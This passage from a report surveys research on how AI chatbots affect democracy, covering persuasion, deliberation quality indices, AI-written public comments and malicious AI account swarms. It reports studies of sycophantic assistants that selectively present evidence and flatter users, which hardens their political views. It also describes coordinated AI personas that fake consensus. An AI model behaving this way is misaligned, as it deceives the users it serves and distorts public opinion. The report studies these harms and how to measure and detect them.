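This experiment is better evidence about everyday use than a single conversation in a survey, but it tested one restrained method on one issue. Instead of only changing a model's instructions, a company could train it to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. A company would probably find it harder to change views on abortion, which came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

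### How agreeable assistants could harden views

An assistant can harden people's views without anyone slanting it, because ordinary training rewards agreeing with the user. Researchers call the resulting flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the view of someone asking for advice. People who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts became less likely to apologize and more convinced that they were right.

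An assistant can mislead in this way without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of evidence, in which the assistant presents the examples one would expect to see if the user were right.

Suppose a voter is 60% sure that the invented pension reform would harm manual workers. If the voter is right, 70% of the relevant cases from other countries show harm, and if the voter is wrong, 30% do. In fact the voter is wrong. Ten representative cases would include about three that show harm and seven that don't, and by Bayes' rule the voter's confidence should fall to about 5%. A sycophantic assistant instead picks seven cases that show harm and three that don't. The odds that the voter is right then go from 1.5 to 1 up to

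1.5 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 44 to 1,

which is a confidence of about 98%. All ten cases are real, and the voter's only mistake is to assume that they are representative.

In an experiment from the same paper, people tried to discover the hidden rule behind number sequences. The 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident by an average of 5.4 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. Unlike people with a sycophantic assistant, those who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule encountered examples that contradicted their guesses. The result may not carry over to politics, because number puzzles involve no party loyalty.

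For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident. People also preferred these chatbots and were poor at recognizing the sycophancy. PsyPost quotes the researchers' warning that this combination could create AI "echo chambers".

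That preference affects how to interpret experiments, because people assigned to a chatbot that challenges them could, outside the laboratory, switch to one that agrees. The rarity of political conversations, which limited the hidden arguments about basic income, also limits sycophancy less. If an assistant normally agrees with users, every political conversation can reinforce the user's view without anyone having to steer it.

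### Measuring whether people can still change their minds

A standard persuasion experiment can miss the hardening of beliefs. If an agreeable assistant moves supporters of a reform from 70 to 75 and an equal number of opponents from 30 to 25, average support stays at 50 and the experiment finds no effect. Researchers can detect the hardening by measuring how far each person moves further toward the side they started on.

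However, someone can hold an extreme view with great confidence and still give it up when the evidence changes. To measure this willingness directly, researchers could randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral assistant for several weeks, then give a random half of each group a strong argument against their view. The invented results below are for people who started at 70.

| Assistant | Rating without the counterargument | Rating with it | Revision |
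|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 | 62 | 8 points |
| Agreeable | 73 | 70 | 3 points |

The agreeable assistant made people 3 points more extreme. More importantly, it made them less responsive to a good argument, which moved them only 3 points instead of 8. The experiment should also include a weak counterargument, because rejecting one shows good reasoning rather than hardened beliefs. Factual questions work best because researchers can check whether the people who changed their views ended up closer to the truth.

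An experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) comes close to this design. Participants discussed an issue with a chatbot and then with other people. Those whose chatbot had opposed their view were more likely to change their stance in the later discussion than those whose chatbot had agreed with them. This difference alone does not show whether agreement hardened people's views or opposition loosened them. Some participants may also have changed their stance to get along with the group, so a private survey afterwards would help show whether their views had really changed.

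### When AI reduces false beliefs or hostility

AI can also weaken firmly held views. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Such beliefs are reputed to resist evidence, so this is a serious objection to the idea that chatbots mainly entrench what people already think. But the researchers told the AI to argue against the belief, and an assistant trained to please its users might not do so on its own.

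People's trust in a chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion of chatbots therefore protects people from manipulation but also makes their false beliefs harder to correct.

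Hostility between parties is a separate outcome. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a party identity and had it discuss an issue that each participant cared about. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or agreeing with one from the other party.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had an AI assistant suggest rewordings during divisive political conversations between people. Both participants became more willing to let their opponents speak, but neither changed position on the policy. Measuring only opinions would have missed this effect.

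### How many people ask chatbots about politics

All of these effects depend on exposure, the second step of the evidence ladder. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. Only about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked how to vote.

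Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political use of Claude rose as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests.

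Some people do ask for a recommendation and get one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic voting options in a mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman to keep a Republican out of the general election. McQue also reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong.

A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. If 0.51% of conversations are about elections and someone has 20 conversations a week, the chance that at least one is about an election is 1 − 0.9949²⁰, or about 10%. The share of users who discuss elections in a given week is probably lower, because people interested in politics have many such conversations and other people have none. Claude's users may also be unusual, since only about 4% of American adults used it in a given week, according to Epoch AI. Per-person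 usage figures from the larger companies would be more informative.

### From conversations to election results

A simple calculation shows how the laboratory effects might add up. Suppose 10% of voters have a political conversation with a chatbot, each conversation shifts the voter's rating of a candidate by 3 points out of 100, and a third of the shift lasts until the election. If every conversation pushes the same way, the average rating across all voters moves by

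0.10 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.1 points.

Other assumptions give quite different answers. The last two rows of the table use the hidden arguments about basic income, which moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25 points out of 100.

| Scenario | People affected | Shift | Share lasting | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations push one way | 10% | 3 | One third | 0.10 |
| 60% push one way and 40% the other | 10% | 3 | One third | 0.02 |
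| All push one way just before voting | 10% | 3 | All | 0.30 |
| Little-known ballot measure, all one way | 10% | 10 | One third | 0.33 |
| One company with 4% of adults slants its assistant | 4% | 1.25 | Already included | 0.05 |
| All companies slant theirs the same way | 50% | 1.25 | Already included | 0.63 |

The estimates in the last two rows are probably too high, because they assume that everyone uses the assistant as much as Velez and colleagues' paid participants did. Still, the final row shows that a weak effect on half the population can matter more than a strong effect on a few people. An effect that widespread would require several competing companies to favour the same side, whether by agreement or because their models share a bias.

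The percentage of votes that change can be smaller or larger than the shift in points on a rating scale. Most voters in a presidential race are not close to switching, so a change of 0.1 points might change far fewer than 0.1% of votes. On basic income, however, a shift of 12 points changed 21% of the hypothetical votes. If 0.1% of 10 million voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 20,000 votes, which is the winning margin in the invented election case. An effect this small would change the outcome of only a few elections.

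Sceptics think even these assumptions are generous. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, and Simon and Altay made a similar case about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Simon later accepted in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI can persuade, but argued that it is unlikely to affect election results significantly in the near future. He worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

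The evidence from recent elections mostly supports the sceptics on this point. There is no sign that the New Hampshire robocalls changed the result. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments around real elections in three countries, but they measured the effects of conversations they had arranged, not how many voters had such conversations on their own. In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, only about 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned those elections. Anthropic found that 0.002% of the conversations in its September sample broke its election rules. However, a company checking its own product may miss some misuse, and people running a covert campaign could use an open model instead.

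None of these figures measures how people voted, and the low exposure before the midterms may not last if more people start treating chatbots as advisers. Even if the sceptics are right about election results, they could still overlook the hardening of beliefs. If agreeable assistants made both parties' supporters equally stubborn, the vote totals would stay the same while fewer people remained open to persuasion.

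Researchers looking for an effect on votes should probably start with judicial races and local ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests and are more likely to ask a chatbot how to vote in them. Few journalists or rival campaigns would correct a bad answer.

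## Measure the quality of deliberation

A persuasion experiment records people's final views, but it can't show whether they reached them by weighing one another's reasons or by giving in to whoever argued longest. Political scientists have two main instruments for finding this out. One scores what people say in a debate, and the other compares what participants believe about an issue with what they want done about it.

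### Scoring speeches

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue. Coders read a transcript, pick out every speech that contains a demand (a proposal about what to do or not do), and code each of those speeches on seven indicators.

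| Indicator | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
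| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: proposes a compromise on the matter at hand |

A justification is complete if it links the reason to the demand. In a 1998 debate in the British House of Commons, one member argued that men and women should be taxed separately because this would give abused women the courage to leave. This argument scored a 2 for level of justification.

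Two of the index's designers independently coded the 56 relevant speeches in that debate and agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgments. Three items raised that figure a little because every speech got the same code on them; for instance, nobody offered a compromise. Without those items, agreement was 87%, and on the level of justification it was 73%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.56 for counterarguments to 0.84 for respect for demands. Coders who hadn't designed the index might agree less often.

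The indicators aren't always positively correlated either. In the nine speeches that coders could score on all three kinds of respect, those more respectful of other people's demands tended to score worse on everything else. Nine speeches are weak evidence, but combining the indicators into a single total could hide such a pattern.

Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their Discourse Quality Index because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. The index also doesn't capture tone of voice or account for people who never get to speak. It measures listening by whether speakers respond to one another, so it misses people who are persuaded by an argument but say nothing. Scudder (2022), in *Listening Quality Index*, proposes a scale that also covers silent participants. Listeners rank higher on it as they meet six conditions in order, including letting the speaker finish,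 recalling what the speaker said, and leaving the speaker feeling heard.

### How fluent text can raise the score

At a meeting about the invented pension reform, a resident might say, "Don't raise the age. My father's back gave out at 58." A coder would probably give this 1 for justification, because it illustrates a point without fully arguing it, and 0 for both counterarguments and constructive politics. The resident might instead read out a chatbot's draft that gives two complete reasons, praises the other side's concern about cost and proposes an exemption for manual workers. That speech would score 3, 3 and 2, the maximum on each indicator, even if the resident had never thought about the cost.

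Before chatbots, a speaker usually had to consider an objection to answer it well, so the text was reasonable evidence of the speaker's thinking. It is weaker evidence now, and the score would be the same whether the resident learned a lot from the draft or nothing.

Automated coders have this problem too. AQuA, which Flechtner (2026) uses in *The Deliberative Deficit*, combines small models trained on human coders' DQI scores, so it can't be expected to detect ghostwriting that those coders would miss. Other studies, such as *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), use a general language model as the rater. Flechtner cites research in which language models used as judges agreed with one another on surface features but missed the substance, so two automated coders that agree may both be wrong. Researchers should compare any automated coder's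 scores with human coders' scores on the forum's own transcripts, separately for speeches written with and without AI.

### Comparing reasons with preferences

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) uses private surveys instead of transcripts. Before and after a forum, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a short list of policy options. The index rests on the idea that two people should agree about policy to about the same degree as they agree about the issue.

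For every pair of participants, researchers calculate c, the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and p, the correlation between their rankings of the options. Both run from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Then

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |c − p| over all pairs).

A score of 1 means that agreement on considerations always matches agreement on policy. Random answers give a score near 0. Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum, but the gap between c and p can be as large as 2, so one pair could in principle score −3.

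Suppose Mara rates five statements about pensions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Tom rates them 4, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Neither changes these ratings after a forum. Mara also keeps her ranking of the options, but Tom changes his.

| Option | Mara | Tom, before | Tom, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the age but exempt manual workers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise contributions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cut pensions | 3 | 1 | 3 |
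| Change nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For the five statements, S is 2 and c is 0.9. For the four options, S is 6 before the forum, so p is 0.4 and the pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Afterwards S is 2, so p is 0.8 and the pair scores 0.8. They still disagree about the best option, but their rankings of the options now match almost as closely as their rankings of the statements.

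*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 forums, mostly panels of randomly selected citizens. The index rose in 16 of them, by about 0.11 on average across participants. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, came when 12 people in Australia discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before they met, most pairs of participants agreed more about the considerations than about the road, which the researchers blame on misleading campaigns by both environmental and development interests. Forums did better when participants first worked out their own rules for the discussion.

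However, the index can reward homogenization. If everyone copies both the ratings and the ranking from the same chatbot, c and p are 1 for every pair and the group gets a perfect score. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity on both considerations and preferences would raise the index. They reply that participants answered in private, and that consistency also improved among pairs who still disagreed. They also think experts' framing is unlikely to explain the gains, because forums include advocates for different sides. This last argument is less convincing if all the participants, and perhaps the advocates, prepare with similar chatbots.

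A fixed survey also can't detect the loss of an argument that isn't on its list. The index measures consistency with the rest of the group, so a participant with good but unusual reasons for a policy may get a low individual score.

### When language models deliberate with one another

Flechtner tests whether groups of language models can deliberate, using the DRI, the automated version of the DQI and a measure of diversity. In each run, five AI agents discussed a topic from a real citizens' assembly for two rounds and took the survey before and after. The 1,980 runs covered 12 topics and 11 setups built from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, including two that mixed models from different companies. Some agents got only a brief request to deliberate, others got detailed instructions to give reasons and engage with opponents, and a control group took the survey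 twice without discussion.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speech quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in DRI, with detailed instructions for models | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between survey answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The models' discussions were about as good as people's, but the models started with a third as much diversity and gained less consistency. Combining models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. In the transcripts Flechtner describes, agents made courteous, well-argued speeches but rarely defended incompatible positions.

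The diversity gap is the strongest of these findings. The difference in DRI is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for the models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people). It also depended on the topic. The models' DRI fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on a Swedish city's policy on begging, but rose by about 0.24 on a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Niemeyer and colleagues report a gain of 0.13 for the people in the Fremantle forum. The models did not converge, but they had little room to do so because they started out nearly identical.

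In a pilot of 60 runs, each agent had a persona based on a cluster of real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because rare views were assigned to as many agents as common ones (one of the five energy personas represented a single person out of 29). The DRI still didn't rise. Agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, and Flechtner infers that they were adjusting their considerations to fit their preferences. That seems doubtful, since such an adjustment should have raised the DRI.

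Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In two follow-up analyses meant to make the comparison fairer, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Consensus among the AI groups also didn't indicate that they were right. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. A logic puzzle has a correct answer, so political discussions may go differently.

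Flechtner lists several limits. The DRI measures a pattern in survey answers, not the reasoning behind it, and does not account for power. The 12 topics come mostly from Western countries, and the models had no special training for deliberation. The test also assumes a deliberative theory of democracy, not an aggregative one. Nobody in the study used AI to deliberate with other people. The study is a good reason not to replace a citizens' panel with simulated citizens, but it provides little evidence about giving the panel an AI assistant.

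### When AI helps people deliberate

The best-known test of such an assistant used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, groups preferred the AI-drafted statements to human ones and moved toward a common position. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

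1. Up to five people each write a short opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top drafts.
5. People rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

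The initial statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the statements revised after criticism gave them more. The findings also held in a demographically representative UK sample. Tessler and colleagues include several of the machine's developers, but they are open about its weaknesses.

Most importantly, participants never talk to each other, which spares them social pressure but gives them less chance to build trust or empathy. Flechtner objects that a statement everyone likes may only be well worded, and suggests using the DRI to find out whether participants took in one another's reasons. The objection is fair, but a group that reads a joint statement, criticises it and ends up less divided has probably done some deliberating.

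Other help is more modest. For example, the assistant that suggested rewordings in divisive conversations made people more willing to let their opponents speak. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could bring such benefits to far more people, because citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, while AI can translate, summarize and moderate for each additional participant at almost no cost. They want to limit AI's role in the decisions.

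### Net and gross harm

Gross harm is a loss considered alone. Net harm is that loss minus the gains from the same use of AI, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose 200 people take part in a city's consultation and make 40 distinct arguments. The next year the city offers an AI writing assistant, and 1,000 people take part and make 60 distinct arguments, but a random sample of 200 of them makes only 30. Contributions have become more alike, which is a gross harm, but the council hears 20 more distinct arguments than before. Anyone who reported only the fall from 40 to 30 would mislead the council about whether to keep the assistant.

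Only gains that depend on the harmful feature should offset the harm. If most of the newcomers joined because of a translation tool that the city could have offered without the writing assistant, their arguments don't offset the harm from the assistant.

An average gain can also hide a loss of influence for people with less common views. Suppose 90% of participants hold common views and 10% hold less common ones. With AI summaries, the share of participants whose main point reaches the final report rises from 60% to 75% in the first group and falls from 50% to 20% in the second. The overall share still rises, from 59% to about 70%.

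This worry is realistic because AI summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints, as Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge. Tessler and colleagues note that a system may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would distort its simulated election.

Larger groups may make the problem worse. To handle 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in two more rounds. If 5% of residents share an unusual view and the seating is random, about 60 tables will have nobody who holds it. At about four fifths of the other tables, only one person will hold it. That person's objection has to remain in the statement through three rounds of merging, although 50 residents share it. The Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight after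 participants criticized its draft statements, which might protect them, but the experiments involved groups of at most five.

An assessor who reports only the net result for the whole forum assumes that gains for many people can make up for losses to a few. The assessor should therefore also report the net result for each group.

### Monitoring one forum over time

A city that holds a residents' forum every quarter could monitor it as follows.

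| What to measure | Sample | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality | 100 random speeches containing a demand, scored by two people who don't know the date or whether the speaker used AI | Quarterly | Lower scores for justification or counterarguments |
| Consistency | DRI surveys of 100 participants and of a control group that doesn't attend | Twice a year | A smaller gain relative to the control group |
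| Unaided understanding | The same 100 participants, who state the best objection to their own view without using AI | Twice a year, after the forum | Fewer people can do it |
| Range of arguments | Effective number of distinct arguments, in equal samples of contributions | Quarterly | A lower number |
| Influence | Share of participants whose main point reaches the final report, by group | Quarterly | A fall for any group |

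Monitoring should begin at least a year before the city introduces an AI tool. If residents already use chatbots at home, data from that year will provide a baseline but won't show what the forum was like without AI. Old transcripts can extend the record of speeches and arguments further back, but nobody can survey past participants about what they thought at the time.

One of the two surveys each year should repeat the same question with new participants, because DRI scores depend heavily on the topic and are directly comparable only when the survey is the same. Reusing a survey also saves work, since building a good one takes several pilot tests, as Niemeyer and Veri (2022) explain in *Deliberative Reason Index*.

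The control group is essential because the DRI can change without deliberation. In a Swedish study that Niemeyer and colleagues include, the DRI of 20 people who only took the surveys fell by 0.12, about as much as the average forum raises it. A change of that size in one meeting therefore means little. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides free software that computes the index and shuffles the answers to show what score chance would produce. The software offers an original and an adjusted formula, so the city should choose one at the start and keep it.

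Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have no agreed threshold for good or bad deliberation, and V-Dem's deliberation scores describe whole countries. The city therefore has to compare the forum's later results with those from the forum's first year. It could reasonably declare deterioration if the average for a full later year shows a fall of at least ten percentage points in the share of people who can state a good objection to their own view, and also a fall in either consistency or the range of arguments. With 100 people in each survey, comparing two surveys with two others can distinguish a difference of about ten points from chance.

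A fall in one group's influence should count as a harm even if everything else improves. Lower speech quality should count only alongside other evidence of harm, because it may mean that the forum has started to attract people who had never spoken at a public meeting.

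## Measure the strain on democratic institutions

Most contact between citizens and government has no fixed limit. People can comment on draft rules, sign petitions, write to legislators and file complaints whenever they like, and officials have to deal with whatever arrives. AI has made submissions much easier to write but no easier to read properly, so institutions may fall behind, misread what the public wants, or shut people out to cope.

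### Comments, petitions and letters

The number of submissions is the easiest indicator to collect, but it can be greatly inflated. Regulations.gov is the US government's site for comments on draft rules. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment there could state how many people the submission represented, and the site added that number to its public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

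Even an accurate count of submissions is hard to interpret. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments they receive, because it focuses on the substance of distinct arguments. More submissions can also be beneficial. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that reports to the city of Boston rose 33% after it introduced a service request app. AI may likewise help people claim what they were already entitled to. If claims rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and 40% still succeed, 200 more people receive what they were entitled to.

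Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a government service. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, so counting requests alone would miss much of the strain. In Britain, Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, only 5% above the previous peak, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. But local government lawyers said that most complaints had grown to ten times their former length.

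Total staff time reflects both the number of requests and how long each one takes. If requests rise by 5% and each takes 90 minutes instead of 60, the workload rises by about 58%. An institution can estimate the total by timing a sample of requests and multiplying the average by the number of requests in its log.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Number of submissions × average staff minutes | Few offices record the minutes |
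| Delay | Median days to a reply, and days for the slowest tenth | Staff cuts also cause delays |
| Machine-written share | A detector's result, corrected for its errors | Error rates change with each new model |
| Authenticity | Share of sampled senders who confirm that they sent or approved the message | Many people don't answer |
| Fit with opinion | Gap between submissions and a representative survey of the people affected | Surveys on specific rules are rare |

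The last indicator needs a baseline, because people who write to the government have never been a random sample. Suppose 60% of comments on a past pension proposal opposed it, compared with 45% of surveyed adults. If 90% of comments now oppose a similar proposal and the survey figure is still 45%, the gap has grown from 15 points to 45. Officials who rely on comments would have a less accurate picture of public opinion than before. A researcher can check whether officials do rely on them by comparing their replies and decisions with both figures.

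An institution can also improve its delay figures by discouraging people from writing. In 17% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by making access harder. Japanese authorities, for example, used IP addresses to block some submissions to an energy consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. Such measures work quickly, but they tend to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Anyone measuring delays therefore also needs to count the participants from each group before and after a restriction.

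So far the strain looks moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but nothing worse than what earlier mass-comment campaigns caused. They do not claim that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Сизов (2026) reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* that complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, but worse housing or better publicity would also produce more complaints.

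### From an experiment to a vote

In the best-known experiment on AI-written letters, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest after training on the students' letters. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators answered the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, and the largest gaps were about four points.

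A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer it, but not that the letter changed a vote. GPT-3 made mistakes that today's models rarely make. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Legislators mostly failed to tell the letters apart even then, so there is little reason to expect them to do so now.

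In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Before the vote, it had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The authority's agenda items usually attract fewer than half a dozen comments. Staff asked a small group of the apparent senders to confirm their messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

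Insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline overstates the evidence, because nobody has established how the campaign used AI and the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and the campaign's organizer said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. State lawmakers have since asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which supported the defeated rules.

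Checking with senders was a good idea, but the sample was far too small. With three denials out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would deny sending a message runs from about 15% to 95%. A hundred replies would narrow the margin of error to about plus or minus ten points. Even then, people whose names someone else had used might be more or less likely to reply than people who had really written, so the authority would also need to follow up with those who didn't reply.

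### Why detecting AI text cannot settle the matter

Before language models, mass-produced comments were easy to spot because many repeated the same text. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation. Only 6% were unique, and seven messages made up 38% of the total. A language model can word every message differently, so institutions have turned to software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

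Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that are right nearly 90% of the time. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 2,000 of them machine-written, and its detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The detector would flag 1,800 machine-written comments and 800 human ones. If the agency discarded every flagged comment, 31% of the comments it discarded would have been written by people.

The same detector is more useful for estimating the overall share:

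machine-written share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives the correct share, (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. But the formula works only if the error rates hold for these comments. If people lightly edit the AI's drafts and the detector now catches only 60% of them, it flags 20% of all comments. An agency that still assumed a 90% detection rate would estimate a machine-written share of 12.5%, and might report that AI use was falling.

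An agency needs to know whether a real person endorses a message, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't show that. Someone who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to express a view they really hold, and a lobbyist can put a stranger's name on a letter that a human wrote. Confirming a sample of senders helps establish whether real people endorse the messages. Credentials that prove someone is a unique person without revealing who they are also help, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend them for public comments and petitions.

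Credentials limit how many messages one person can send, but even with them, a well-argued letter is no longer a sign of effort. An agency that wants to know how strongly people feel will therefore have to ask them in some other way.

### False consensus from AI swarms

Social media often has no agency to check who is speaking. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep persistent identities, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like common sense by having apparently unrelated people express it in many communities. People form their views partly by looking at what others think, but a thousand accounts run by one operator provide no more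 independent evidence than one account.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Its four levels for grading cases help prevent people from calling every AI-assisted campaign a swarm.

| Level | What the AI does | Example or evidence |
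|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for people | AI-made videos and songs promoting Ethiopia's access to the Red Sea |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Maintains distinct characters that people direct | The invented election case, if staff ran the accounts |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | No clear evidence at scale |
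| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate aims | Speculative |

According to the follow-up paper, mixed operations are likely to come before autonomous ones. Real influencers or party supporters would pick AI-written messages and post them from their own accounts, so a search for fake accounts would miss these operations.

To detect swarms, the *Science* paper proposes continuous monitoring for coordination that independent accounts would be unlikely to produce by chance. Platforms would submit their detectors to public audits and publish audited figures for bot traffic. A network of universities and civil society groups, which the paper calls an AI Influence Observatory, would standardize evidence and publish verified incident reports. Looking for coordination doesn't require judging whether posts are true. However, real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden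 bursts of similar posts, and an operator could train a swarm to imitate these campaigns. Platforms also may not look very hard, because fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue.

None of these figures shows that a swarm has done harm. During Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A better sign of false consensus would be the gap between what people believe and what they think others believe. Suppose 30% of adults support a proposal and the average guess is 35%. If support stays at 30% while the average guess rises to 50%, something has made the proposal look much more popular than it is. A standard opinion survey could ask people what they think others believe at little cost. Ordinary news coverage can also distort people's guesses, so a wider gap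 wouldn't prove that a swarm caused it.

Evidence of AI interference in elections is mixed. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* cites research that found it in only 19 of 112 elections. It also cites Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after the surprise success of a candidate whose campaign had used AI bots. The annulment is a serious institutional consequence, but it doesn't show that the bots changed the result.

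### The cost of verification and trust in information

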